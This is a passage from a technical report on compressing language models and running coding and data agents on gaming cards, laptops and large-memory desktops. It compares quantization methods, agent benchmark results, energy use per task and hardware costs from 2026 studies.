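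Later work has improved the method. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds corrections that reduce the gap in training loss between NVFP4 and 16 bits from 0.94% to 0.59% in tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training recipes but notes that the results may not carry over to larger runs or to training after pretraining. QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning at home, differs from all of this work because it keeps a 4-bit model frozen and trains a small addition to it.

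How much accuracy a finished model loses when converted to 4 bits depends on the method and on which parts are converted. When Liu and colleagues converted the weights, cache and activations (the values that pass between layers) of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, its average score fell from 74.5% to 62.3%. With FlatQuant, a more elaborate method that also used 4 bits for all three, the model scored 72.2%. With AWQ, which converted only the weights to 4 bits, it scored 73.7%.

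### A 27-billion-parameter model in 5.9 GB

The most extreme compression of a capable agent model so far comes from PrismML, a company that grew out of research at Caltech. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* (November 24, 2026) presents a 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B. Each weight in a ternary model can only be −s, 0 or +s, where s is a scale shared by the weight's group.

Choosing among three values for each weight takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. An earlier version of the model, documented in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, also stores one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, which adds 0.125 bits per weight for a total of 1.71. At that rate, 27 billion weights take up about 5.8 GB. The part of the model that handles images may account for the rest of the model's size, since PrismML stored it in 4 bits in that version.

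Packing five ternary weights into one byte takes 1.6 bits per weight, which is close to 1.585. This works because five weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256 values. Separate 2-bit codes are easier to unpack but take more space. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* uses them for a smaller model and needs 34 bytes for every 128 weights, or 2.125 bits per weight. In that format, a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 7.2 GB and still fit on a 12 GB gaming card, with room for about 80,000 tokens of history in an 8-bit cache.

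With only three values and s = 0.55, the four example weights would become 0.55, −0.55, 0 and 0.55, which preserves little more than their signs. Plain rounding to three values would probably ruin a model. Even with 3-bit weights, the 32-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' tests lost about 3 points, and the smallest model lost more than 10. PrismML's own scores, shown below, are much better than that would suggest.

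| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B, uncompressed | Ternary Bonsai 2.5 (November) | Change | Ternary Bonsai 2 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 60.1 | −10.7 | 52.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 75.6 | −5.0 | 60.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 87.6 | 83.0 | −4.6 | 83.8 |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 27 | −3.1 | 0 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 90.5 | −2.7 | 51.2 |
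| BigCodeBench (writing code) | 61.5 | 60.3 | −1.2 | 57.2 |
| τ³-Bench (multi-turn tool use) | 72.8 | 73.9 | +1.1 | 69.1 |

The November model loses the most on Terminal-Bench, almost 11 points. It loses about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and on LiveCodeBench, and improves only on τ³-Bench. PrismML reports 30.1% for the uncompressed model on DeepSWE, well below the 42.2% that Qwen reported, so PrismML's scores are best compared only with each other.

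The September model lost only 4 points on LiveCodeBench but 42 on AppWorld, and it solved nothing on DeepSWE. Tests on short coding problems alone would have made it look nearly as good as the original. PrismML says it then worked to improve how the model handled long sequences of tool calls, in which small errors can add up, and to stop it from thinking too long and getting stuck in loops. Two months later, most of the loss on agent tasks was gone. Much of the damage from extreme compression therefore seems repairable, at least for the kinds of task on these benchmarks.

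### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The makers of DeepSeek-R1, for example, used 800,000 of its outputs to train several smaller models. A distilled model fits on cheaper hardware but learns only what the examples cover. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.6% on a test of tool use, compared with about 70% for the ordinary version. They suspect that DeepSeek-R1 had little skill with tools to pass on. Distilling from a model trained as an agent might well work better.

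Pruning removes parts of a model. Dong and colleagues set individual weights to zero and found that this usually harmed tool use more than quantization did. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can instead remove whole experts, such as those the model rarely uses on some sample text. Removing half the experts would nearly halve the file size, but it would not make the model generate text much faster, because the model would still use as many experts per token. An expert rarely used on the sample text may also turn out to be important for someone else's work.

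### What happens to agents

Much of the evidence that 4-bit quantization barely reduces accuracy comes from tests in which a model answers each question once. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models on maths, science and programming questions. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits with AWQ lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.8 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by 1.4. Scores fell more on harder questions. With the activations and cache also quantized to 4 bits, the larger model lost 4.2 points on competition maths but nothing on primary-school problems.

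The loss also depended on how a model had learned to reason. At 3 bits, a model trained with reinforcement learning lost 15 points on the competition problems, while a distilled model of the same size lost 10. Quantization could therefore be especially harmful to agents, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train them.

However, an agent can test its work and try again. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) studied this with four coding models: three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small. They ran each model on 115 programming-competition problems, with three random seeds, at 16 bits and with its weights quantized to 4 bits by either AWQ or GPTQ. The agents could run code up to five times per problem and read the output before submitting a program.

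No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the models solved so few problems that the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of a few points. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 48 of its 345 attempts at 16 bits, 37 with AWQ and 38 with GPTQ. All three Qwen models did slightly worse under both methods, while Devstral did slightly better.

The agents' behaviour changed much more clearly. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17 problems at the first try, without running any code, and 10 after testing. With AWQ it solved none at the first try and 25 after testing. The total stayed close, at 25 instead of 27, only because the agent could test its programs. Under GPTQ, by contrast, Devstral made valid tool calls on only 1.2% of problems, down from 8.7%, and all its solutions came at the first try. Under both methods, fewer of Devstral's programs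 crashed, and more gave wrong answers or ran out of time.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found something similar in customer service. They tested six Gemma and Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to resolve a request. They ran 456 conversations for each combination of model, precision and subject area. No model's final score changed significantly.

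But one of them, Gemma-4-31B, made far more mistakes along the way. In conversations about phone problems, its calls to tools it did not have rose from 649 to 1,646, or from 19.5% to 38.3% of all its tool calls. Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for aeroplane mode. All but 3 of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had also called by mistake.

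Jang and colleagues explain this by near ties. A model scores every possible next token, and rounding the weights shifts the scores a little. The shift changes the model's choice only if two tokens had almost the same score, and in those places the model was already making mistakes some of the time. The explanation fits Qwen3.6-27B, which rarely called a wrong tool at 16 bits and did not get noticeably worse at 4. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a mixture-of-experts Gemma model started with almost the same error rate as Gemma-4-31B and made only about 5% more wrong-tool calls after compression.

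The final score hid the extra errors at 4 bits because τ²-bench ends a conversation only after ten failed tool calls. Gemma-4-31B recovered from failures equally well at both precisions and usually stayed under that limit. When Jang and colleagues rescored the records, counting only conversations that succeeded with at most two failed calls, the gap between 16 and 4 bits grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. Simply repeating the list of available tools in a prompt after each failure cut the error rate at 4 bits to 2.9%.

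### Why the studies disagree

Dong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the others. They tested compressed models on twelve agentic tasks and found that 4-bit quantization reduced performance by only 1% to 3% on tool use and on planning workflows, but by 10% to 15% on what they call real-world applications. These include simulated science experiments, text adventure games and planning puzzles.

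Model size probably explains part of the difference. Dong and colleagues' real-world tests used models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and small models lose more when compressed. On some of the workflow tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model lost up to half its score, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing. The loss also depends on the compression method. AWQ kept acceptable scores even on the real-world tasks, so the 10% to 15% drop does not apply to every 4-bit model.

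The other likely reason is that the tests differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. A wrong move in a text adventure can spoil the rest of the game, while Mehboob and colleagues' agents could rewrite a faulty program and τ²-bench allowed ten errors. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) set no limit on attempts within two hours, and quantization did not change what their agents solved.

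If this is right, a good 4-bit model with around 30 billion parameters should be nearly as useful as the original for fixing code that has tests. Using it to send emails or delete files would be riskier, because a single mistake can do harm.

### The energy cost of a finished task

Success rates do not measure the time and electricity that retries use. Abkin and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two models on 29 coding and data-analysis tasks, using an A100 data-centre chip. The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token. On some tasks, however, they used more energy per completed task, typically 66% more and in the worst case 3.5 times as much. They generated more tokens on these tasks because of malformed tool calls, wrong answers and repeated runs of tests that had already passed.

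In one task, the agent had to write a database query to summarize sales. The 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens and used 29% more energy overall. Both versions completed the task ten times out of ten, so they would have scored the same on an ordinary benchmark.

The same reasoning applies to speed. An 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 28.7 GB, which limits an RTX 5090 to about 62 tokens per second, compared with 105 for the 4-bit version. The 4-bit version should therefore finish writing sooner unless it needs at least 1.7 times as many tokens, approximately. If it needed 59% more tokens, as in the sales query, it would lose nearly all of its speed advantage.

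When memory is short, 4-bit models can use less energy than 8-bit ones. Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, ran several agents on one chip. With four agents and plenty of memory, the 4-bit models used 49% more energy per completed task than the 8-bit ones, although they used 10% to 25% less for identical calls. When memory was short, the 4-bit version of Devstral used less energy because it left more memory for the agents' histories. When the researchers took away that extra memory, with 16 agents on the chip, its energy use per completed task rose by 34%.

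Gaming cards are nearly always short of memory. On an RTX 5090, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B leaves room for about 41,000 tokens of history, compared with 220,000 for the 4-bit version. For an agent on a long task, that extra room probably matters more than the difference in electricity use.

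## What agents on a single card or laptop have been measured doing

An RTX 5090 can hold a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B and about 220,000 tokens of history, enough for an agent to work on one task for hours. Most published evidence on how well such agents work comes from the companies that make the models and chips. Independent tests from the second half of 2026 are fewer and mostly show worse results.

### Gaming cards with 24 to 32 GB

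Qwen released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. Besides the SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE scores given earlier, Qwen reports 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The model scored 33.4% on JobBench, a set of professional tasks.

Qwen also published results for its largest model and for the leading closed models of that month:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max | Best closed model listed |
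|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 56.6 | 73.0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 55.9 | 69.4 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The 27-billion-parameter model gets about 80% of the best score on the first two benchmarks but only about 60% on the last two. DeepSWE has long tasks, and in NL2Repo-Bench the agent has to write a whole code repository, so the small model seems to fall further behind as the work gets longer.

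The model runs quickly on a good card. NVIDIA measured 131 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with multi-token prediction, and gittensor-model-hub got a similar 137 with a different file and program. AMD measured up to 51.8 tokens per second on its own 32 GB card, the Radeon AI PRO R9700.

A 24 GB card can hold a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, but not its full context. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes Microsoft's program for running models locally, which connects the model to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The 4-bit model takes up about 18 GB, and Meswani gives a context limit of 64,000 tokens on 24 GB cards and the full 262,000 on 32 GB cards. In Hessling's test, the previous Qwen model used 22.1 GB with a 19 GB file and a context of about 65,000 tokens, which supports the lower limit.

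At its default settings, the model also writes an average of about 110,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the testing company's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Writing that much takes 14 minutes at NVIDIA's speed and 35 minutes at AMD's, not counting the time spent using tools and reading prompts.

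Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, is another model for the same cards. NVIDIA says it fits on an RTX 5090 at full context length. At about 5 bits per parameter, its file would be roughly 19 GB. In Qwen's comparison, it scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well below even the older Qwen3.6-27B, and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below that model. Qwen is a competitor, and Muse Glimmer might do better in a harness chosen by Meta.

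### Cards and laptops with up to 16 GB

PrismML's 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B has the highest scores of any model that fits in 16 GB, though the scores are the company's own. A more conventional choice is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with a file of about 12 GB. It has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them per token. NVIDIA reports up to 256 tokens per second for OpenAI's open models on an RTX 5090. A 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti has a quarter of that card's memory bandwidth, so a reasonable guess for it would be 60 tokens per second.

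Much smaller models run fast on almost any computer. In *Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo*, the smallest Gemma model tested wrote 109 tokens per second and needed less than 3 GiB of memory. But small models may not be able to use tools reliably, which agents need to do. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models as agents in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, and the smallest, Gemma 4 E4B, failed every task in every attempt. It could write code but couldn't reliably format its replies as the harness required. A Qwen model of similar size did use tools successfully in a different harness, as described below, so the failure may come from the combination of model and harness as much as from the model itself.

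### Laptops with 32 to 64 GB of unified memory

A laptop with this much unified memory can easily hold Qwen3.8-27B but reads its weights slowly. AMD reports up to 24.5 tokens per second on the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor for laptops and small desktops. Ordinary decoding reads the whole model file for each token, so with a 17 GB file, the chip's memory bandwidth of about 256 GB/s would allow only 15 tokens per second. AMD therefore probably used speculative decoding. At 24.5 tokens per second, generating the output for an average Intelligence Index task would take about 75 minutes.

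Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab released on November 20, 2026, suits these machines better. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 26 billion parameters. Unusually, each token passes through the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, which adds computation, and apparently some ability, without adding parameters to store. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives a file size of about 20 GB and repeats the maker's advice to use an Apple machine with at least 32 GB of memory. The release also includes a drafter for speculative decoding, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

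The repeated layers slow the model somewhat because they are too large for the chip's fast cache, so the chip has to read them from memory again on each pass. Artificial Analysis counts 5.4 billion active parameters with the repeats and 3.1 billion without. At the file's average of about 6 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 4 GB per token with the repeats. An M4 Max with a bandwidth of 400 GB/s could generate at most about 100 tokens per second, still four times its limit with Qwen3.8-27B.

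Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports 48.2% on DeepSWE, the best result among open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, however, Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B tied at 20. Inkling used about 38% more tokens per task than Qwen, although Thinking Machines Lab promotes looping as a way to reach answers in fewer tokens. Inkling still finished in 9 minutes on average, compared with 38 for Qwen, because it generates tokens much faster. Those times come from hosted services, and a laptop would take longer.

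The news report *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes Inkling 2 Mini building a flight simulator on a MacBook during a flight. It illustrates that the agent needs no internet connection, but a single success that somebody chose to publicize is weak evidence of reliability.

| Memory | Model | File size | Tokens per second | Scores as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
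| Up to 16 GB | Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 5.9 GB | – | DeepSWE 27%, Terminal-Bench 60.1% (PrismML) |
| Up to 16 GB | gpt-oss-20b | about 12 GB | up to 256 (RTX 5090) | 60% of data-preparation tasks (Nixon and colleagues) |
| 24 to 32 GB card | Qwen3.8-27B | 17 to 18 GB | 131 (RTX 5090), 51.8 (Radeon R9700) | DeepSWE 42.2%, Terminal-Bench 73.0% (Qwen) |
| 24 to 32 GB card | Muse Glimmer 30B | about 19 GB (estimate) | – | SWE-bench Pro 51.2%, Terminal-Bench 51.7% (Qwen) |
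| 32 to 64 GB unified | Qwen3.8-27B | 17 to 18 GB | 24.5 (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | As above |
| 32 to 64 GB unified | Inkling 2 Mini | about 20 GB | at most about 100 (M4 Max, estimate) | DeepSWE 48.2% (Thinking Machines Lab) |

### Reproducing known software flaws

The study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, cited earlier on quantization, is one of the more detailed independent tests of local agents. It uses ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark built from real flaws in open-source programs. The agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce a file that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. Developers do this to confirm a bug report. The researchers ran twelve configurations of Qwen models three times on each task, or 360 runs in total. A run could last up to two hours, and the agents had no internet access.

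| Model | Bits per weight | Weights | Easier tasks: runs solved (of 18) | Harder tasks: runs solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 16 | 8 GB | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16 | 18 GB | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 14 GB | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 27 GB | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16 | 54 GB | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B mixture-of-experts | 4 | 18 GB | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B mixture-of-experts | 8 | 35 GB | 16 | 2 |
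| Qwen3.5 35B mixture-of-experts | 16 | 70 GB | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 16 | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B mixture-of-experts | 16 | 70 GB | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 27 GB | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16 | 54 GB | 17 | 4 |

The agents succeeded in 211 runs. They succeeded in 85.2% of runs on the six easier tasks, where even the model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in most of its runs. However, almost any file counted as a solution for two of those tasks.

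The success rate on the four harder tasks was 18.8%, and the two smallest models solved none of them. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that these tasks require the dense 27-billion-parameter model. But the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did just as well at 16 bits and was much faster. In the Qwen3.6 generation, its median run on the harder tasks took about 10 minutes, compared with 75 for the dense model.

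Quantization mostly changed the speed. On the harder tasks, four of the five quantized configurations came within one run of their 16-bit originals. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, solved eight runs at 8 bits and four at 16. The 8-bit version wrote 41.5 tokens per second instead of 23.3, and two of its four extra successes would have exceeded the two-hour limit at the slower speed. The other two could easily be luck. On the easier tasks, the 8-bit version solved four fewer runs than the 16-bit version, so both finished with 21 out of 30. A different time limit could have favoured either one.

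García-Carrasco and colleagues used an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card with 96 GB of memory, though they describe it as a consumer product. Of their twelve configurations, only the two smallest models and the two 4-bit ones would fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Together, these four succeeded in 58 of 72 runs on the easier tasks and 2 of 48 on the harder ones.

The most successful configuration on the harder tasks, Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits, would just fit on a 32 GB card. An 8-bit cache would leave room for perhaps 130,000 tokens of history, but the median run on those tasks produced about 150,000 tokens, and the tools added more. The harness would have to shorten the history, which might lower the score. A 4-bit version would leave enough room, and the older models lost little at 4 bits, but the study did not include a 4-bit Qwen3.8.

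How the agents failed is probably more informative than the exact counts, since a difference of one or two runs could be chance. Almost every run, including those that failed, described the flaw correctly near the start. The agents had trouble turning a correct explanation into a file that was right in every detail. Of the runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded with the first file. From the third file onward, each attempt had about a 3% chance of success. One agent submitted 243 different files that all contained the same mistake, while another found a similar mistake in its 28th file by looking closely at its own output.

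On the harder tasks, failed runs also processed more tokens than successful ones, a median of 7.7 million against 1.0 million. Someone running such an agent at home might do better to stop it after a few failed attempts and start over.

### Preparing survey data

Nixon and colleagues tested how well an agent could prepare survey data. Rules on personal data often forbid researchers to send individual records to a cloud service, so they have good reason to do this work on their own machines. The data came from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from the age of 14 to 32. Across 20 tasks, the agent had to combine and recode raw survey files into 102 variables, such as income or education. It wrote a program in the statistical language R, ran it and corrected errors. The researchers then compared its data with a version that experienced colleagues had prepared by hand.

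A task counted as complete only if every variable in it was right. For categories, at least 95% of the entries had to match, and numbers had to match almost exactly. Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 75% of the tasks and Qwen3.6-35B completed 73.3%. Among the models for 8 to 16 GB machines, gpt-oss-20b completed 60% and Qwen3.5-9B 53.3%. Ministral 3 14B completed 38.3%, though it is larger than Qwen3.5-9B. Nixon and colleagues based the hardware requirements on quantized versions of the models, so a 4-bit version on a gaming card might not get exactly the same scores.

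To check whether the errors affected research results, they also ran the same simple regressions on the correct data and on data from the best and worst models. The data from Gemma 4 31B gave identical results. Ministral's program ran without a warning and its data looked fine, so a researcher who read only the output would have had no reason to doubt it. But the program had stored some missing incomes as "1" instead of "−1", which changed the estimated effect of having paid work at 19 on income at 32 from −£38.60 to +£10.60.

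Most of the models did well on common variables such as sex or body mass index and worse on those with survey-specific rules. None ever completed the housing tenure task. When Nixon and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with brief ones, only 63.1% of the variables the best model produced were correct. Much of that drop came from different ways of recording missing answers, which a person could also have got "wrong" without being told which to use.

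### Editing another model's weights

The two studies above cover work that resembles a model's training data. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) tests agents on rarer work. An agent gets the weights of a small language model and must either work out how someone changed the model, give it a particular behaviour or teach it a skill. The agent can run code but can't use ordinary training. On many tasks, it can also try out the small model a limited number of times. Scores range from 0, for no improvement on the starting point, to 100, for a perfect result.

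GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5 and Inkling 2 Mini scored 4.1. Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini are a few points apart here, as on most tests, and both are far behind the other two.

More memory on a home computer would not have closed the gap, at least with the models that Moreira and Lumburovska tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7, two open-weight models too large for a gaming card, scored 4.4 and 4.5. The cheapest closed models did little better than Qwen, with 8.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6.8 for GPT-6 Luna.

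The open models used at least as many turns as the strongest agents, but most of their edits achieved nothing. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 234,000 tokens per run, ten times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Generating that many tokens would take half an hour on an RTX 5090 at the speed NVIDIA reports, and more than two and a half hours on AMD's laptop processor.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The closed models ran in their makers' own agent programs, which shorten long histories automatically, while the harness for the open models dropped the oldest turns. Moreira and Lumburovska also limited each reply from an open model to 32,768 tokens, far below what Qwen recommends for long reasoning. But Qwen used the same limit on its in-house coding benchmark, where the model scored 79.0%, and the harness is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 40 points.

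### Why makers' scores and independent results differ

Scores on the same benchmark depend on who runs the test. For example, PrismML's DeepSWE score for the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B was 12 points below Qwen's own. Qwen ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. A different agent program, with other tools or another way of handling a long history, could plausibly account for most of the gap.

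Results also depend on time limits and retries. On its in-house coding benchmark, Qwen gave the model up to eight hours per task. García-Carrasco and colleagues set a two-hour limit, which cut off 7 of the 16-bit model's 12 runs on the harder tasks before it was done. Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 40% of them will succeed at least once in three tries about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Retries help a home user only if the user can tell which attempt worked.

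At 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B doesn't fit on any gaming card. Someone with a 24 GB card would use a 4-bit file and a quarter of the context window that Qwen used in its tests. The makers of compressed files don't always test them thoroughly. gittensor-model-hub compared its 4-bit version with another one on 20 questions, and both got 75%. With so few questions, either version's true score could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

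Comparing two correct scores can mislead if they come from different versions of a benchmark. In Qwen's table, the small model beats Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, 61.7% to 53.4%. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models, and copied Claude's score from Anthropic's results on the original benchmark. In the same table, Claude leads by about 5 points on Terminal-Bench and NL2Repo-Bench.

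Tuning to the benchmarks, whether deliberate or through leaked tasks, is the hardest problem to measure. Qwen3.8-27B's scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index hint at it. In August 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the model had scored 52, one point behind open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. By November its score was 20, though the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis appears to have changed the index, since other scores fell too.

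The scores did not all fall equally. The first Inkling, a much larger model than Inkling 2 Mini, had 41 points on the old index according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, and has 25 on the new one according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*. Qwen3.8-27B went from 11 points ahead of it to 5 behind. The two Inkling scores may come from different settings, and the new index may favour larger models. But the same pattern would appear if a small model's developers had fitted it closely to the older tests. The low scores on the weight-editing benchmark, which came out after Qwen3.8-27B, also fit that explanation.

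### Which tasks a single machine handles

An agent running a model of about 30 billion parameters on a single card seems dependable for common programming and data work when the instructions are detailed and a test can catch mistakes. The clearest case is fixing a bug in a program with good tests. Even there, "dependable" means that the agent usually succeeds and the user can see when it hasn't. Nixon and colleagues' best model left a quarter of its tasks incomplete, and they recommend that a person review the code.

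The same machine is much less reliable on long projects, unusual problems, and work that must be exactly right but gives no useful feedback. It can still succeed sometimes, as Qwen3.8-27B did in 8 of 12 runs on the harder CyberGym tasks. That may be enough for someone who can try many times and needs only one success, so a low average score is not good evidence that a local agent can't do harm.

Models for 16 GB machines can do some of the same work but need closer checking, because their errors can be hard to see. For models below about 8 billion parameters, success depends heavily on how well the model and harness work together.

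Saving money is a weak reason to run an agent at home. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest hosted models, 28 points at $0.15 per task, and gives Qwen3.8-27B 20 points. An RTX 5090 running Qwen would use about two cents' worth of electricity for the same task. At its launch price of $1,999, the card would have to complete around 15,000 tasks to pay for itself, with worse results. Better reasons are to keep data private, to work with a missing or unreliable connection, and to avoid an operator who can watch or refuse. Most people with such reasons are like Nixon and colleagues' survey researchers, but avoiding an operator also appeals to people whom a hosted service would turn away.

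## Large-memory desktops and small clusters

A desktop with 128 to 512 GB of memory costs more than a gaming card and can hold models many times larger, but it usually runs them more slowly. Larger models are often better at long tasks, although on the weight-editing benchmark the two large open models did no better than Qwen3.8-27B.

### Memory, bandwidth and price

In August, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip and up to 512 GB of unified memory. Its memory bandwidth is 1.2 TB/s, 50% more than the previous model's. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a much smaller Linux computer with 128 GB. Several companies sell desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 and 192 GB of memory, of which the graphics unit can use 160 GB. The table includes the RTX 5090 for comparison. The last column is each machine's bandwidth divided by the size of the Qwen3.8-27B file, 17 GB.

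| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price, autumn 2026 | Ceiling with Qwen3.8-27B, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 | 71 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $10,799 | 71 |
| AMD PRO 495 desktop (Minisforum) | 192 GB | 273 GB/s | $7,399 | 16 |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,995 | 16 |
| DGX Spark | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,999 | 16 |
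| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 at launch | 105 |

The Mac prices come from Miller (2026), *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, and Notebookcheck. The DGX Spark prices come from Funk (2026), *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026) covers the AMD machine.

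Memory now accounts for much of the cost. Apple charged $4,000 to upgrade the previous Mac Studio to 512 GB until it withdrew the option in March 2026 (MacRumors, *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage*, 2026). The same upgrade now costs $15,500. The price of the 128 GB DGX Spark has risen from $3,999 at launch to $6,995. Two 256 GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512 GB model (Udinmwen, 2026). The pair has the same total memory and twice the total bandwidth, but the buyer has to link the two machines.

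In its announcement, Apple compares the M5 Ultra's speed only with that of other Macs, reporting prompt processing up to four times faster than on the M3 Ultra. AMD reported up to 24.5 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on its previous chip, and the new one has only about 7% more bandwidth. A gaming card is faster and cheaper than any of these desktops for models that fit on it.

### Laguna S 2.1 on one DGX Spark

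Mixture-of-experts models make better use of a large, slow memory. Poolside, which makes coding models, released Laguna S 2.1 in July 2026 and said it could run on a single DGX Spark. The model has 117.6 billion parameters and uses 8.5 billion per token, according to Morishige (2026), in *Tried running the 118B code-specialized MoE "Laguna S 2.1" on DGX Spark*.

The programmer Solmaz puts the weights of the 4-bit version at 70 GB. They should fit easily in 128 GB, but Solmaz runs other programs on the same machine and found it hard to make room. A DGX Spark can freeze when it runs out of memory. A 64 GB machine can't hold this file, although Solmaz suggests that a 2-bit version would fit. *Laguna-S-2.1-Spark-Agentic* lists Poolside's own Q4_K_M file, which uses a more common format, at 89.4 GiB, or about 96 GB.

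Solmaz lists speeds of about 2,300 tokens per second for reading and 21.6 for writing with speculative decoding. At those speeds, the 40-turn task from earlier would take about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent writing, compared with 5 minutes for Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090. That is slow but usable, and the model has four times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B.

A modified build, also titled *Laguna S 2.1 NVFP4*, raises the speed on a DGX Spark from 19.1 to 32.0 tokens per second by compressing the attention layers as well. This makes the file only about 4 GB smaller, but the model uses its attention layers for every token, unlike most of its experts, so the chip reads about 4 GB less per token. At the DGX Spark's peak bandwidth, that should save 15 milliseconds per token, and the measured saving was 21 milliseconds. The build's makers found no significant loss of quality, including on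 SWE-bench. On a 96 GB workstation card, the same build generated 145.7 tokens per second.

### The size of a trillion-parameter model

At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Kimi K2, an open-weight model of that size, caches a compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for a history of 262,144 tokens adds only 18 GB.

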